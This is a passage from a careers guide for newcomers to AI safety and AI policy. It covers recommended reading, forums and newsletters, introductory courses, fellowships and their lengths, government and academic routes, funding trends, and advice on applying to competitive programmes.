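6. The Institute for Progress report on the July letter from AI company employees, because it takes a policy argument apart. It asks separately whether companies are close to automating AI research, whether that would be dangerous, and whether building the option to slow down is a good response. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less certainty about how far this would speed AI up or how dangerous it would be.
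7. *AI 2040* together with the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, because a detailed plan is easiest to judge beside detailed objections.
8. AI Now's *Artificial Power*, for concerns about workers and corporate power that most of the other items neglect.

For practical proposals, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* covers subjects such as company transparency and preparation for international talks.

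### Where people argue

Much of the debate happens on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where researchers post drafts and strangers criticise them. Both are good places to find objections to a new paper. Their regular readers worry about AI much more than most people do, so a post that is popular there may be unpopular elsewhere. The ethics camp has its own meeting places, including Bluesky and FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

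Newsletters are the easiest way to keep up, and reading two that disagree is more useful than reading five that agree. Transformer follows American policy from a viewpoint sympathetic to AI safety, but it also reports disputes within that camp. Its article *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called June's Great American AI Act the most serious AI safety bill so far, and described how safety advocates disagreed over whether it was good enough. Ball's *Hyperdimensional* covers similar subjects from the right. Import AI, by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is good on research, while ChinaTalk and Concordia's *AI Safety in China* help people who don't read Chinese.

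### Courses and fellowships

BlueDot Impact runs the standard introductory courses, one on technical AI safety and one on governing frontier AI. Taking a course lets a newcomer find out whether the work interests them before applying for anything longer.

Most people then apply for a fellowship, in which they do a research project with a mentor. The table shows how long the programmes last, as advertised in early 2026.

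| Programme | Length | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | 3 months | Funded policy work for professionals |
| Talos Fellowship | 7 months | Reading group, Brussels summit and optional paid placement, for graduates who want EU policy careers |
| ERA:AI Fellowship | 8 weeks | Paid research in Cambridge, on safety or governance |
| Pivotal Research Fellowship | 9 weeks | Mentored research |
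| MATS | 12 weeks, plus 6 to 12 months for some | Mentored research in Berkeley, mostly technical |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | Research with an experienced mentor |

Part-time programmes such as SPAR suit people who can't leave a job or a degree. Journalists can apply to the Tarbell Center, which also offers grants and residencies.

### Government, universities and independent work

In Washington, the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place people with technical knowledge in government offices. Junior think tank jobs are another common way in. Pathways to Policy's *List of Organizations* notes which American groups hire beginners. It recommends the American Enterprise Institute for its large internship programme, and Brookings for regular entry-level hiring that leads to other policy jobs. The list may be out of date, since it still links to Coefficient Giving's old website, so applicants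 should check each employer's current vacancies.

Universities offer more time and independence but less contact with the strongest models. Justen reports that 71% of new AI PhDs join industry and 20% stay in academia, while in 2011 the split was about equal. Lawyers, economists and political scientists lose less by staying at a university, because they rarely need much compute. The Future of Life Institute funds PhD students, including some who study AI governance between the United States and China. A doctorate often takes five years, so it is a poor choice for someone who expects AI to automate research by 2028, but a good one for someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that change will be slower.

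A newcomer can do independent work without anyone's permission. Amram built his tracker because he could not find a good one. According to Granted AI, a site that lists grants, the Institute for Progress pays $10,000 for each ambitious AI project proposal it publishes, and authors need no affiliation. Some researchers also openly seek collaborators, such as Vinny Pimpale, who invites people in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Updates from the AI Team* to co-author work on AI and nuclear deterrence. A good reply to such an invitation could help a newcomer more than another fellowship application.

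Frontier companies also hire policy and safety researchers, though people who worry about AI disagree over whether to work there.

### What employers need

Funding is growing much faster than the supply of experienced staff. According to figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving, Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and the investment group Macroscopic gave a total of $490 million in 2025 and expect to give $1.7 billion in 2026, though some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. Longview expects to give $350 million with the equivalent of 13 full-time staff, or about $27 million per person, so good grantmakers are probably scarce too.

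New organisations need people to run them before they can supervise many beginners. For 2026, GovAI planned to adapt its talent programmes to support careers other than research and policy work. Someone who has run a budget, hired a team or organised a large conference may therefore be more useful than another generalist who has only read about the field.

Policy jobs require more than research. The AI Policy Institute advertised for a *Director of Policy* to analyse bills, turn technical research into short briefs, use opinion polls to support recommendations, brief congressional staff, run workshops and speak to the press. Few people are good at all of these, though an advertisement doesn't show which skills an employer struggles to find.

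The well-known fellowships are very competitive. GovAI takes about one applicant in 220, and LawAI received more than 6,000 applications in 2025. If every application had GovAI's average odds and the results were independent, someone who applied to ten fellowships would have about a 4% chance of getting at least one place. Strong candidates have much better odds, but a rejection is still very weak evidence about whether an applicant could do the work.

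Newcomers should therefore apply to several programmes, keep another source of income, and spend some of their time on work that others can read. An employer learns more from a careful eight-page analysis of one clause in a bill than from a general statement of concern about AI. Existing expertise also helps. A nurse who knows how hospitals buy software, or a civil servant who has run inspections, knows things that most AI researchers would take years to learn.
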